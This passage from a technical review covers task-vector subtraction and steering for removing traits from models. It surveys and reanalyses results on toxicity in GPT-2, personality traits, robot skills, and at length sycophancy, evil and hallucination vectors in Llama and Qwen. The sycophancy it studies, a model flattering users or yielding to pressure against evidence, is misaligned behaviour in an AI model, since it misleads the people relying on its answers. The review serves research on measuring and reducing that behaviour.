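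Results varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4 to 2.7 percent, well below the 10 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy on photographs of scenes fell only from 68.3 to 50.8 percent. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that the scenes overlapped too much with ImageNet, but leaving the overlapping ImageNet classes out of the control made little difference. They found a better predictor in the gain from fine-tuning, since tasks that improved more when the vector was added also got worse by more when it was subtracted. They suggest that the vector's direction is less clear when the gain is small. Identifying celebrities fits the pattern, since fine-tuning improved it only slightly and subtraction worked less well.

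Negation is therefore harder, as they acknowledge, when the model already shows the unwanted behavior strongly. A very sycophantic model may be difficult to correct this way, because further training on flattery may change it little.

### Making GPT-2 less toxic

For the language experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the comments rated above 0.8 in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings from 0 to 1. They then had each version of the model continue the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial" a thousand times and used the Detoxify classifier to count the toxic continuations.

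| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments (λ = 1) | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0% | above 10 billion |

Subtraction beat the obvious alternative, fine-tuning on non-toxic comments (toxicity rated below 0.2), on both measures. Subtraction produced 8 toxic texts out of a thousand and fine-tuning produced 18, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty.

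Subtraction reduced toxicity less in smaller models. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.3 to 1.8 percent in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 percent in GPT-2 Small. Ilharco and colleagues also tested the edited models on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring toxic output, and report that the models still have a lot of room for improvement on its most challenging prompts.

The rise in perplexity had to be small because the experimenters capped it in advance. They tried λ from 0 to −1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the strongest subtraction that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the base model's. The subtracted model's perplexity therefore could not have exceeded 16.9, however destructive a stronger subtraction would have been. The experiment measures how far toxicity falls within that limit.

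The rule also hides how suddenly the damage can begin. In GPT-2 Small, the reported subtraction raised perplexity by only 0.1, from 25.2 to 25.3. The search probably stopped before λ = −1, because perplexity more than tripled there when Yoshida and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model. If so, the next step of 0.1 in λ must have pushed perplexity past the limit. A model could also lose an ability that Wikipedia text doesn't exercise and still meet the perplexity limit.

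### The toxicity results in log-odds

Adding the toxic vector to GPT-2 Large raised the rate of toxic output from 4.8 percent to 57 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.8 percent. The rise of 52 percentage points is 13 times the fall of 4, but the fall was limited because a rate cannot go below zero. Log-odds have no such floor. The base model's log-odds were ln(0.048/0.952) = −2.99. Adding the vector raised them by 3.3 to +0.28, and subtracting it lowered them by 1.8 to −4.82.

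| Model | Change in log-odds when adding (λ = 1) | Change when subtracting (tuned λ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | +3.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | +3.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-2 Small | +3.8 | −0.4 |

These figures are only suggestive, because the two coefficients may differ in size. Addition used λ = 1, while subtraction used whichever value between 0 and −1 passed the perplexity test, which Ilharco and colleagues don't report. If the change in log-odds were proportional to λ, a change of −1.8 in the largest model would correspond to λ = −0.56. The data are therefore equally consistent with a symmetric response at λ near −0.6 and with a response at λ = −1 in which subtraction is about half as strong as addition.

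The same arithmetic gives about −0.3 for GPT-2 Medium and −0.1 for GPT-2 Small. That would mean more can be subtracted from the larger models before perplexity rises, not that each unit of subtraction has a larger effect on them. It would also explain why the search stopped so early in GPT-2 Small.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty because the negated model produced only 8 toxic texts. The true change in its log-odds could be anywhere from about −1.1 to −2.6. To test symmetry, researchers would need to measure toxicity rates at equal and opposite values of λ, using far more than a thousand texts at each value.

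### A proof for a small transformer

Tangent-space theory explains negation for networks that behave linearly. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved results for a nonlinear transformer with only one layer and one attention head. Each of their tasks is a two-way classification with its own pattern vector μ. Every token in an input is μ, −μ or an irrelevant vector, and the label depends on whether μ or −μ appears more often.

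The relation between two tasks comes down to a single number, the dot product of their pattern vectors. Call it ρ. It is 0 for unrelated tasks, positive for aligned tasks (learning one helps with the other) and negative for contradictory ones. The edited model is θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂, and the goal is to do well on task 1 and badly on task 2. Li and colleagues prove that the edit succeeds under these conditions:

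- **Unrelated tasks (ρ = 0):** any λ at or below zero works. The limit on the loss for task 1 rises in proportion to the size of λ, so a very strong subtraction can still do harm.
- **Contradictory tasks (ρ < 0):** λ must be negative, but no further below zero than a limit on the order of 1/ρ².
- **Aligned tasks (ρ > 0):** the guarantee holds only if the alignment is not too strong, and only for λ between zero and a small positive number. It therefore covers no actual subtraction. For negative λ, the proof shows that the loss on task 1 grows roughly in proportion to |λ|ρ until it levels off.

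The proof also requires enough training data and steps for each fine-tune to reach near-zero error. A bigger gap from practice is that the base model starts with random weights close to zero, so it has never learned task 2. For unrelated tasks, λ = 0 already counts as successful forgetting. The theorem shows that subtracting τ₂ can leave task 1 intact and doesn't give the model a skill it never had. It doesn't cover negating a behavioral trait, which means weakening something the base model already does. A trait like sycophancy also doesn't reduce to counting one kind of token.

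Li and colleagues checked the predictions on a full-sized image classifier that sorts digits into odd and even. They colored the digits red or green and varied how color correlated with parity. In the aligned case, for instance, red digits were usually odd in both datasets, and in the contradictory case the second dataset reversed this pattern. They searched for the λ between −1 and 2 that gave the widest gap in accuracy between the task to keep and the task to forget.

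| Relation between tasks | Measured correlation | Best λ | Task to keep | Task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.16 | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory | −0.85 | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| Aligned | 0.89 | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |

For unrelated tasks, the model performs at chance on the task it was meant to forget. For contradictory tasks, it scores far below chance because it still uses color, which now indicates the wrong answer. For aligned tasks, no subtraction does better than leaving τ₂ out.

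Their language experiment is closer to trait removal because the model starts with the ability that the subtraction is meant to remove. Li and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They then subtracted a vector trained on the first Harry Potter novel alone. At λ = −1, the overlap between the model's continuations and the real text fell by 37 percent for that novel, 35 percent for the second Harry Potter novel and 15 percent for *Pride and Prejudice*. With LoRA on the larger Phi-3-small, the scores fell by 56, 42 and 21 percent. (The paper prints 52 percent for the second novel, but its scores of 0.2688 and 0.1563 give 42.)

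In Phi-1.5, the related book lost almost as much as the target book. By analogy, subtracting a vector trained on flattering answers might also weaken similar behaviors, such as tact or deserved praise.

### A bound on the side effects

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, approached the problem from the other side and asked how much subtracting one task's vector can harm a different task. For λ between 0 and −1, they proved that the loss on a control task j rises by a limited amount:

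loss_j(θ₀ + λτ_i) − loss_j(θ₀) ≤ LC(3/2 + ε)

C is an upper limit on the squared length of each task vector. L measures the curvature of the control task's loss near θ_j, the weights that fine-tuning on the control task would produce. ε is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two task vectors, so it is near 0 when they are all nearly orthogonal.

The proof bounds the squared distance between the edited model and θ_j by 2C(1 + ε), so the edited model's loss is at most LC(1 + ε) above the loss at θ_j. It then adds LC/2 to account for the difference in loss between θ_j and the base model.

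Zeng and colleagues assume that fine-tuning on the control task has reached a point where the loss is flat, and that the loss curves no more sharply than L throughout the region the edit can reach. They don't assume that the vectors are nearly orthogonal, and the bound grows only from 1.5LC to 2.5LC as ε rises from 0 to its maximum of 1. Short vectors matter more than orthogonal ones, and on two CLIP models Zeng and colleagues measured lengths of 1.8 to 3.2, less than 0.7 percent of the length of the base weights.

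λ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so at λ = 0, where nothing has changed, the bound still permits a rise of at least 1.5LC. It therefore gives no information about how side effects grow with λ. It also doesn't address whether the target skill disappears, since a random vector of the same length satisfies it while removing almost nothing. Applying it to a trait would require a separate fine-tune for every ability worth protecting, and a limit on average loss is only loosely connected to how a model behaves in conversation.

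### Removing skills from robot policies

In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of negation's side effects. They studied vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their main policy, built on a language model with half a billion parameters, had learned ten simulated tabletop skills, such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove. For each skill, they trained a LoRA expert in a run separate from the policy's training, computed the expert's task vector, and subtracted it from the ten-skill policy.

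They measured success in closed loop, meaning that the edited policy carried out each task from start to finish. Every movement changes what the camera sees next, so small errors can accumulate, much as an early word in a generated answer influences the words that follow. Wang and colleagues subtracted each of the ten vectors at λ = −1 and tested all ten skills after every edit, with 20 attempts per combination. They counted a target as suppressed if it succeeded in at most 20 percent of attempts. The results fell into three groups:

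- For five skills, the target was at or below 15 percent success, and the other nine skills kept 58 percent of their original success rate on average.
- Three skills resisted, with two still at 100 percent and one at 30 percent.
- For two skills, the target fell to zero, but so did all nine others.

An edit could damage other skills even when it failed to remove the targeted one. Subtracting the vector for putting a bowl on the stove left that skill at 100 percent, but opening the middle drawer fell to 20 percent and putting the bowl in the top drawer fell to zero.

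The effect was far from linear in λ. The table shows the success rate on the target skill, in percent, as the subtraction grew stronger.

| Target skill | λ = −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1.25 | −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 80 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the plate to the stove | 95 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn on the stove | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0 |

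The success rate for pushing the plate fell from 100 percent at λ = −0.75 to 0 at λ = −1. The change is abrupt partly because a slightly worse grasp doesn't affect the score until the robot drops the object. At λ = −1.5 every target skill failed, but by then the edit was breaking the policy as a whole. The threshold also depends on the training run. Wang and colleagues trained the drawer expert three times with the same settings, and subtracting the three vectors at λ = −1 left success rates of 0, 70 and 5 percent on that skill.

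Wang and colleagues then chose a λ for each of the five skills they could suppress selectively and tested the edits again from 20 new starting positions.

| Target skill | Chosen λ | Target successes | Success retained by the other nine, on average | Success rate of the worst-affected skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | −0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | −1 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
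| Put the bowl in the top drawer | −1 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the stove | −1 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | −1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

All five edits suppressed their target skills at the new positions, although the test included only skills that had already proved suppressible. The edits were much less reliable at sparing other skills. Testing only the targets would have made all five look completely successful, including the cream-cheese edit, which disabled nearly everything. An average over controls can also hide damage, since four of the five edits eliminated at least one unrelated skill.

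Adding the drawer vector also made the policy worse at opening the drawer. Success was 95 percent before any edit, 0 percent at λ = −1 and 50 percent at λ = 1. By the symmetry test described earlier, the odd part is 25 points and the even part is −70, so most of the change was damage that occurred whether the vector was added or subtracted. A ceiling effect can't explain the fall to 50 percent, because a ceiling only limits improvement. A random vector of the same length lowered the skill by only about a quarter, so the drawer vector's length doesn't fully explain the damage.

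Subtraction damaged the other skills even though the ten task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.01. The similarity was about the same on another set of tasks, which all involved putting an object in a basket, but the control skills succeeded only 5.8 percent of the time after subtraction. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the movements the tasks share are responsible. The bound from Zeng and colleagues allows for such damage even when ε is close to zero, because it grows with the squared length of the vectors. The drawer vector had a length of about 83, which puts C near 6,900, compared with about 10 for the CLIP vectors.

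Subtracting several vectors at once did more damage. Subtracting two skills' vectors at λ = −0.71 left the remaining skills with an average success rate of 10 percent, and subtracting three or more at even smaller coefficients made the whole policy fail.

Wang and colleagues also compared subtraction with methods that retrain the policy to forget the drawer skill. All the methods reduced success on that skill to 0 in 20 attempts, but their effects on the other nine skills differed greatly.

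| Method | Average success on the other nine skills | Data needed for removal |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 93.3% | none |
| Subtraction | 73.9% | none, once the vector exists |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | examples of the skill to forget |
| NegGrad+ | 66.1% | examples to forget and to keep |
| Gradient difference | 88.3% | examples to forget and to keep |
| Retraining without the skill | 95.6% | the full training set for the other skills |

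NegGrad+ and gradient difference both combine gradient ascent on the unwanted skill with ordinary training on examples of the other skills. Even with those examples, only gradient difference preserved the other skills better than subtraction did.

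## Subtracting sycophancy and personality traits

Personality traits are a stricter test of negation than toxicity because each has two opposite ends. Subtracting a high-extraversion vector should make a model more reserved, and subtracting a low-extraversion one should make it more outgoing.

### Reversing a personality trait

Sun and colleagues subtracted each of their ten personality vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at λ = −1. They used the same interview questions as in their sweep of positive coefficients, with scores from 1 to 5.

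| Trait | Base model | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the score, but their results contradict this. All ten subtractions left the score below the base model's, although the drop for low extraversion was only 0.05. For every trait, subtracting the low-trait vector still left a higher score than subtracting the high-trait vector. Whether the vector is high-trait or low-trait therefore matters, but a general fall in all the scores hides this effect.

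The low-agreeableness vector is the clearest case. Adding it lowers agreeableness by 2.91 points, and subtracting it lowers agreeableness by another 0.64 instead of raising it. By the symmetry test, the odd part is about −1.1 and the even part about −1.8, so more of the effect is common to both signs than reverses with the sign. The same calculation for all ten vectors gives:

| Trait | High-trait vector, odd part | High-trait vector, even part | Low-trait vector, odd part | Low-trait vector, even part |
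|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.36 | −0.60 | −0.69 | −1.49 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.07 | 0.18 | −0.60 | −1.03 |
| Extraversion | 1.57 | 0.12 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Agreeableness | 1.05 | −0.60 | −1.14 | −1.78 |
| Neuroticism | 1.54 | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.60 |

Three of the five high-trait vectors have almost no even part, but for every low-trait vector the even part is larger than the odd part. Testing only the high-trait vectors would therefore suggest that negation works better than it does. For low neuroticism, the odd part also has the wrong sign, because subtracting the vector left the model less neurotic (1.75) than adding it did (2.20).

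A simple explanation is that subtracting any of these vectors lowers every score. With a high-trait vector, this general drop adds to the expected drop, and the result looks like a clean reversal. With a low-trait vector, the general drop counteracts the expected rise. If the two vectors for a trait were exact opposites apart from this shared drop, the shared drop would be between 0.7 and 1.4 points, and the reversible effect between 0.2 and 0.7 points.

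The scoring probably contributes to the drop. The model was prompted to imagine being a real person, but after subtraction its replies included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". The judge's scale runs from "not at all" through neutral to "strongly", so a model that denies having feelings may score low on neuroticism because it reports no worry, and low on extraversion because it reports no enjoyment of company. Sun and colleagues take the disclaimers as a sign that subtraction also removed some general conversational ability, which all ten fine-tunes had trained. Scoring only the replies without disclaimers would help separate the two explanations.

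### Subtracting a sycophancy vector

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) subtracted vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To make an ordinary task vector, they prompted each model to show the trait, kept the coherent answers that showed it, and fine-tuned the model on them. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the edited models' answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

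Without special prompting, the base Llama model scores only 3.6 on sycophancy, which leaves almost nothing to subtract. Perin and colleagues therefore tested subtraction with prompts that elicit each trait. They used five prompts per trait, combined each with 20 questions, and sampled ten answers to every combination. They compared the ordinary task vectors with three methods that need no fine-tuning: activation steering, Steer2Edit, and their own training-free vector. The last two turn a steering vector into a weight edit.

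| Model and trait | Base model | Ordinary task vector subtracted | Activation steering | Training-free vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 58.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 26.0 | 79.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 53.7 | 14.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 24.5 | 12.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 3.1 |

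Subtracting an ordinary task vector cut the sycophancy score by about two-thirds on Llama and five-sixths on Qwen, even though the prompts asked for sycophancy. Coherence on the sycophancy questions rose from 89 to 97 on Llama and from 97 to 99 on Qwen, so the lower scores were not the result of gibberish. Across the six subtractions, accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by at most 1.8 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

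The Llama scores behind the 32.3 average varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation of about 27 points, up from 8 in the base model. Perin and colleagues note that intermediate averages often come from mixing prompts that still elicit the trait strongly with prompts that hardly elicit it. A user whose prompt still elicited the trait strongly would see little benefit from the subtraction.

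Perin and colleagues also tried a contrastive task vector, the difference between a fine-tune on answers that show the trait and a fine-tune on answers that avoid it. Subtracting it lowered the trait further than subtracting the ordinary vector did in all six cases. In two cases the model also lost most of its math ability, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 77.1 to 0.3 percent for the hallucination vector on Llama and from 78.5 to 15.7 percent for the evil vector on Qwen. The contrastive vectors came from short training runs, and Perin and colleagues multiplied them by 4 to 18, so the large coefficients may have caused these losses rather than the contrast itself.

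### A weight edit without fine-tuning

The training-free method starts from a steering vector s, which is the average output of one part of the network on answers that show the trait, minus its average output on answers that avoid it. Dividing s by its length gives the unit vector s̄. The next step is to find a change to the weight matrix W that pushes the matrix's output along s̄.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, W = Σσᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, called its singular value decomposition. Each piece responds to one input direction vᵢ, produces one output direction uᵢ, and has a strength σᵢ. If μ is the average input to the matrix, the edit is

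ΔW = s̄qᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μᵀvᵢ)σᵢvᵢ

and the new weights are W + λΔW. For an input x, the edit adds λ(qᵀx)s̄ to the output. It always pushes along the same line, but the strength of the push depends on the input.

When λ is positive, the signs in q guarantee a push toward the trait for the average input, but not for every input. Suppose W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the average input is (2, −1), and the trait direction s̄ is (0, 1). Then q is (3, −1), and ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (3, −1). The average input gets a push of (3 × 2 + 1)λ = 7λ toward the trait. An input of (0, 1) gets a push of −λ, away from the trait, because it differs so much from the average.

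ΔW has the same overall size as W, so λ = 0.05 changes a matrix by 5 percent of its size. For sycophancy, Perin and colleagues used 0.05 in six middle layers of Llama and 0.04 in seven layers of Qwen. They edited only the output matrices of the attention modules and flipped the sign of λ to suppress the trait.

These edits were more effective than ordinary task vectors in all six tests and hardly changed the control scores, apart from a 5.9-point loss in math with Qwen's hallucination edit. They also suppressed the traits more than activation steering did, although both use the same kind of direction. The weight edits covered several layers and the steering only one, so Perin and colleagues also added each one at the same single layer, over the same range of coefficients. The weight edit still produced more of the trait for a given loss of general knowledge. Steering adds the same vector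 at every position in the text, while the strength of the weight edit varies with the input, which may partly explain its advantage. Steer2Edit lowered Llama's sycophancy score further, to 5.3, but also lowered its MMLU score by 6 points.

### Why these results are not a symmetry test

On Llama, adding the ordinary sycophancy vector raised the score by 86 points, from 3.6 to 89.6, while subtracting it lowered the score by 60 points, from 92.1 to 32.3. These changes can't be used to test symmetry because Perin and colleagues measured addition with plain prompts and subtraction with eliciting prompts, and the test needs the same g(0) for both.

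Using the same set of prompts for both addition and subtraction would not help much, because with plain prompts, subtraction could lower Llama's score by at most 3.6 points, and with eliciting prompts, addition could raise it by at most 7.9. A fair test would use prompts on which the base model scores near the middle of the scale. The two experiments also measure different things, since addition changes how the model behaves by default, while subtraction, as tested here, changes how well it follows an instruction to flatter.

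In a separate set of tests, Perin and colleagues both added and subtracted the vectors on the same questions. These questions were of a different kind from those used to make the vectors. For sycophancy, a user describes their background and opinions, and the model chooses between two answers. The score is the percentage of answers that match the user's opinion. For evil, a higher score means better moral judgment, and for hallucination it means more truthful answers, so adding either vector should lower the score. All of these results use the training-free vectors.

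| Test | Llama, added | Llama, base | Llama, subtracted | Qwen, added | Qwen, base | Qwen, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment (evil vector) | 45.7 | 50.1 | 55.5 | 44.8 | 48.7 | 53.3 |
| Truthfulness (hallucination vector) | 35.0 | 37.6 | 39.2 | 28.3 | 48.0 | 52.8 |
| Agreement on language research | 97.9 | 95.3 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 88.0 |
| Agreement on philosophy | 94.4 | 91.2 | 88.2 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
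| Agreement on politics | 82.7 | 83.5 | 75.3 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 80.3 |

Some of these effects are nearly symmetric. Moral judgment moves by 4 to 5.5 points in each direction on both models. On Llama, agreement about language research and philosophy moves by about 3 points each way. Those scores are near 100 percent, so log-odds give a better comparison, and on that scale addition is about one and a half times as strong as subtraction. Other effects are asymmetric. Adding the hallucination vector to Qwen lowers truthfulness by almost 20 points, but subtracting it raises truthfulness by fewer than 5. In politics, both edits lower Llama's agreement with the user, and neither moves Qwen as expected.

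Sycophancy also changed much less when measured by opinion agreement than on the judge's scale. Subtraction cut Llama's judge score under eliciting prompts from 92 to 15, but it lowered opinion agreement by only 3 to 8 points. The edited model still sides with the user on 75 to 92 percent of questions. Qwen's agreement fell by at most 5 points.

### Two-way interventions on the network's own directions

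Other researchers have looked for sycophancy directions they can strengthen or weaken without a fine-tune. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, edits one weight matrix in one layer by shrinking or amplifying its strongest singular direction. In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, shrinking this direction steadily lowered the rate at which the model chose the user's answer. Amplifying it made the model sycophantic on neutral inputs. A signal-to-noise ratio computed from the weights alone identifies the layer to edit and sets a limit on how strong the edit can safely be.

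Compared with the personality results, this is better evidence that a trait can be adjusted in both directions, but a steady decline is not necessarily proportional. Noël also reports that strong compression reduces capability nonlinearly. On one small model, Gemma-4-E2B, a moderate edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

Activation steering gives less regular results. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) extracted a sycophancy direction from multiple-choice questions by comparing hidden states for answers that agree with the user and answers that don't. They added the direction to one layer at strengths of −3 and +3, and a judge rated the model's answers to 20 prompts about mistaken beliefs.

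| Model | Strength −3 | Unsteered | Strength +3 | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 | 16.4 | 10.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 5.9 | −5.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 | 12.8 | 7.5 |

On SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, amplification is about four times as strong as suppression, while on OLMo 3 only suppression has a clear effect. The drops on SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 are less than twice their standard errors, so they could be due to chance. All three models score near 16 when steered downward. This judge may give roughly that score to an ordinary polite answer, which would have left little room for a larger drop.

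Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tried to reduce sycophancy with vectors for general roles. Each role vector is the difference between a model's hidden states when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant. They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 philosophy questions, showing the two answers to each question in both orders. They measured sycophancy as the log-odds of the answer that matches the user's opinion.

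| Vector | Change in log-odds, Gemma | Change in log-odds, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic, added | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate, added | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 | −0.76 |

Agreeable roles had little effect on sycophancy in Gemma, unlike critical roles. Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator changed the log-odds by only −0.05, +0.10 and +0.05. Roles with opposite names need not have opposite vectors. The Judge vector on Gemma is closer to Peacekeeper (cosine similarity 0.65) than to Skeptic or Devil's Advocate. Whether adding or subtracting a vector reduces sycophancy can also depend on the model. Adding the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced it on Gemma, but Kelkar and colleagues had to subtract them on Qwen.

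Sycophancy fell as the critical roles' coefficients increased up to the chosen value, but the curves over the full range of positive and negative coefficients were not monotonic. At the largest coefficients on Qwen, some vectors broke the model. The Pacifist vector, for example, made it repeat the same phrase.

On Qwen, random vectors lowered the log-odds by 0.76 on average at a coefficient of +200 and by 1.10 at −200, so random disturbance in either direction made the model look less sycophantic. Qwen originally agreed with the user 84 percent of the time, and a broken model choosing at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so damage alone can look like successful removal of sycophancy. A study of subtraction can detect this by testing a random vector of the same size, or by checking whether the model still gives most of its probability to the two allowed answers. Yang and colleagues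 used the second check to rule out layers where steering broke the answer format.

### One word for several behaviors

Even when the model is undamaged, a lower score on one sycophancy test is weak evidence of lower scores on others. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on successive training stages of the same models. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, a set of opinion questions measures agreement with the user's views, and ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings or avoiding direct advice. After its final training stage, SmolLM3 scored 43, 92 and 75 percent on the three tests, in that order.

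Training could also move the scores in opposite directions. Between SmolLM3's pretrained version and the end of its supervised fine-tuning, the rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 66 to 53 percent, while social sycophancy rose from 41 to 77 percent. Someone who measured only the first rate would conclude that this training had reduced sycophancy.

Subtracting only the weight change from preference training would probably remove little sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues linked sycophancy partly to human preference ratings, but in the same comparison, models already had at least 92 percent of their later sycophancy score before preference training began, across all nine combinations of model and test. This suggests that a useful sycophancy vector could come from earlier training.

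Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate mechanisms inside the network. They studied three behaviors:

- **Sycophantic agreement:** the model repeats a false claim by the user, such as 18 − 12 = 5, although it knows the right answer.
- **Genuine agreement:** the model agrees with a claim that is true.
- **Sycophantic praise:** the model flatters the user directly, whether or not the claim is true.

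They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly when no user gave an opinion. For each behavior, they took the difference between the average hidden states with and without it as the behavior's direction. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly orthogonal to both throughout.

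To check that the model uses these directions separately, they steered along each one and measured all three behaviors. Each cell lists the change in the steered behavior, then the largest change in either of the other two, in percentage points. The figures are averages over experiments that steered one layer at a time.

| Behavior steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
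| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The separation is clear, but this experiment does not test whether sycophancy can be removed. The unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims on questions they could answer, so Vennemeyer and colleagues only increased sycophantic agreement and praise. Genuine agreement was already at its maximum, so they only decreased it.

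The separation was weaker in realistic conversations. In a test with several rounds of pressure, steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model switched sides, adding 0.14 and 0.10 switches.

Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a single "sycophancy" vector derived from mixed examples can shift several distinct behaviors at once because it overlaps with the directions of all the behaviors in the mixture. The same reasoning probably applies to a task vector. Subtracting one trained on flattering feedback could make a model praise less without making it better at keeping its correct answers.

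A vector can also affect more than the trait it is named for. Under eliciting prompts, subtracting the training-free hallucination vector from Qwen lowered its sycophancy score from 64.7 to 6.6, almost as much as subtracting the sycophancy vector did. The two traits may share a mechanism, since both involve asserting things without good grounds. Alternatively, subtracting either vector may weaken the model's tendency to obey a system prompt that asks for bad behavior.

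### Resisting pressure without refusing corrections

As noted earlier, zeroing a small set of sycophancy-related weights made models worse at accepting reliable corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common methods of reducing sycophancy have the same effect.

Their test has two turns. First, the model answers a question. If the answer is correct, the user objects and proposes a wrong answer without giving a reason. The yielding rate is how often the model then switches to a wrong answer. If the first answer is wrong, the model receives evidence for the correct one, either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. The updating rate is how often the model then corrects itself. A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate.

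Ma and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to keep correct answers under pressure. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B on held-out questions.

| Dataset | Yielding | Updating from a reference note | Updating from the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
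| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On EX-FEVER, the model lost more of its ability to accept good evidence than it gained in resistance to pressure. On PopQA both behaviors improved, so the loss is not inevitable. Across the four models and four datasets, this training lowered yielding in 12 cases, and in 9 of those at least one updating rate got worse. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers gave a similar result, lowering yielding in 13 cases and worsening at least one updating rate in 9 of them. These counts include very small losses, such as the 3-point drop on TruthfulQA, which corresponds to about two questions.

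Training on both goals together helped but didn't remove the problem. With preference optimization, 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset still improved on one measure while getting worse on another.

The responses to pressure and to evidence appear to share parts of the network. Ma and colleagues ranked neurons by their influence on each behavior, and 38 to 90 percent of the top 50 were the same for both, depending on the model and dataset. The average change in hidden states under pressure also pointed in a similar direction to the change caused by evidence, with cosine similarities from 0.40 to 0.84. Weakening the response to pressure along that direction will therefore tend to weaken the response to evidence too.

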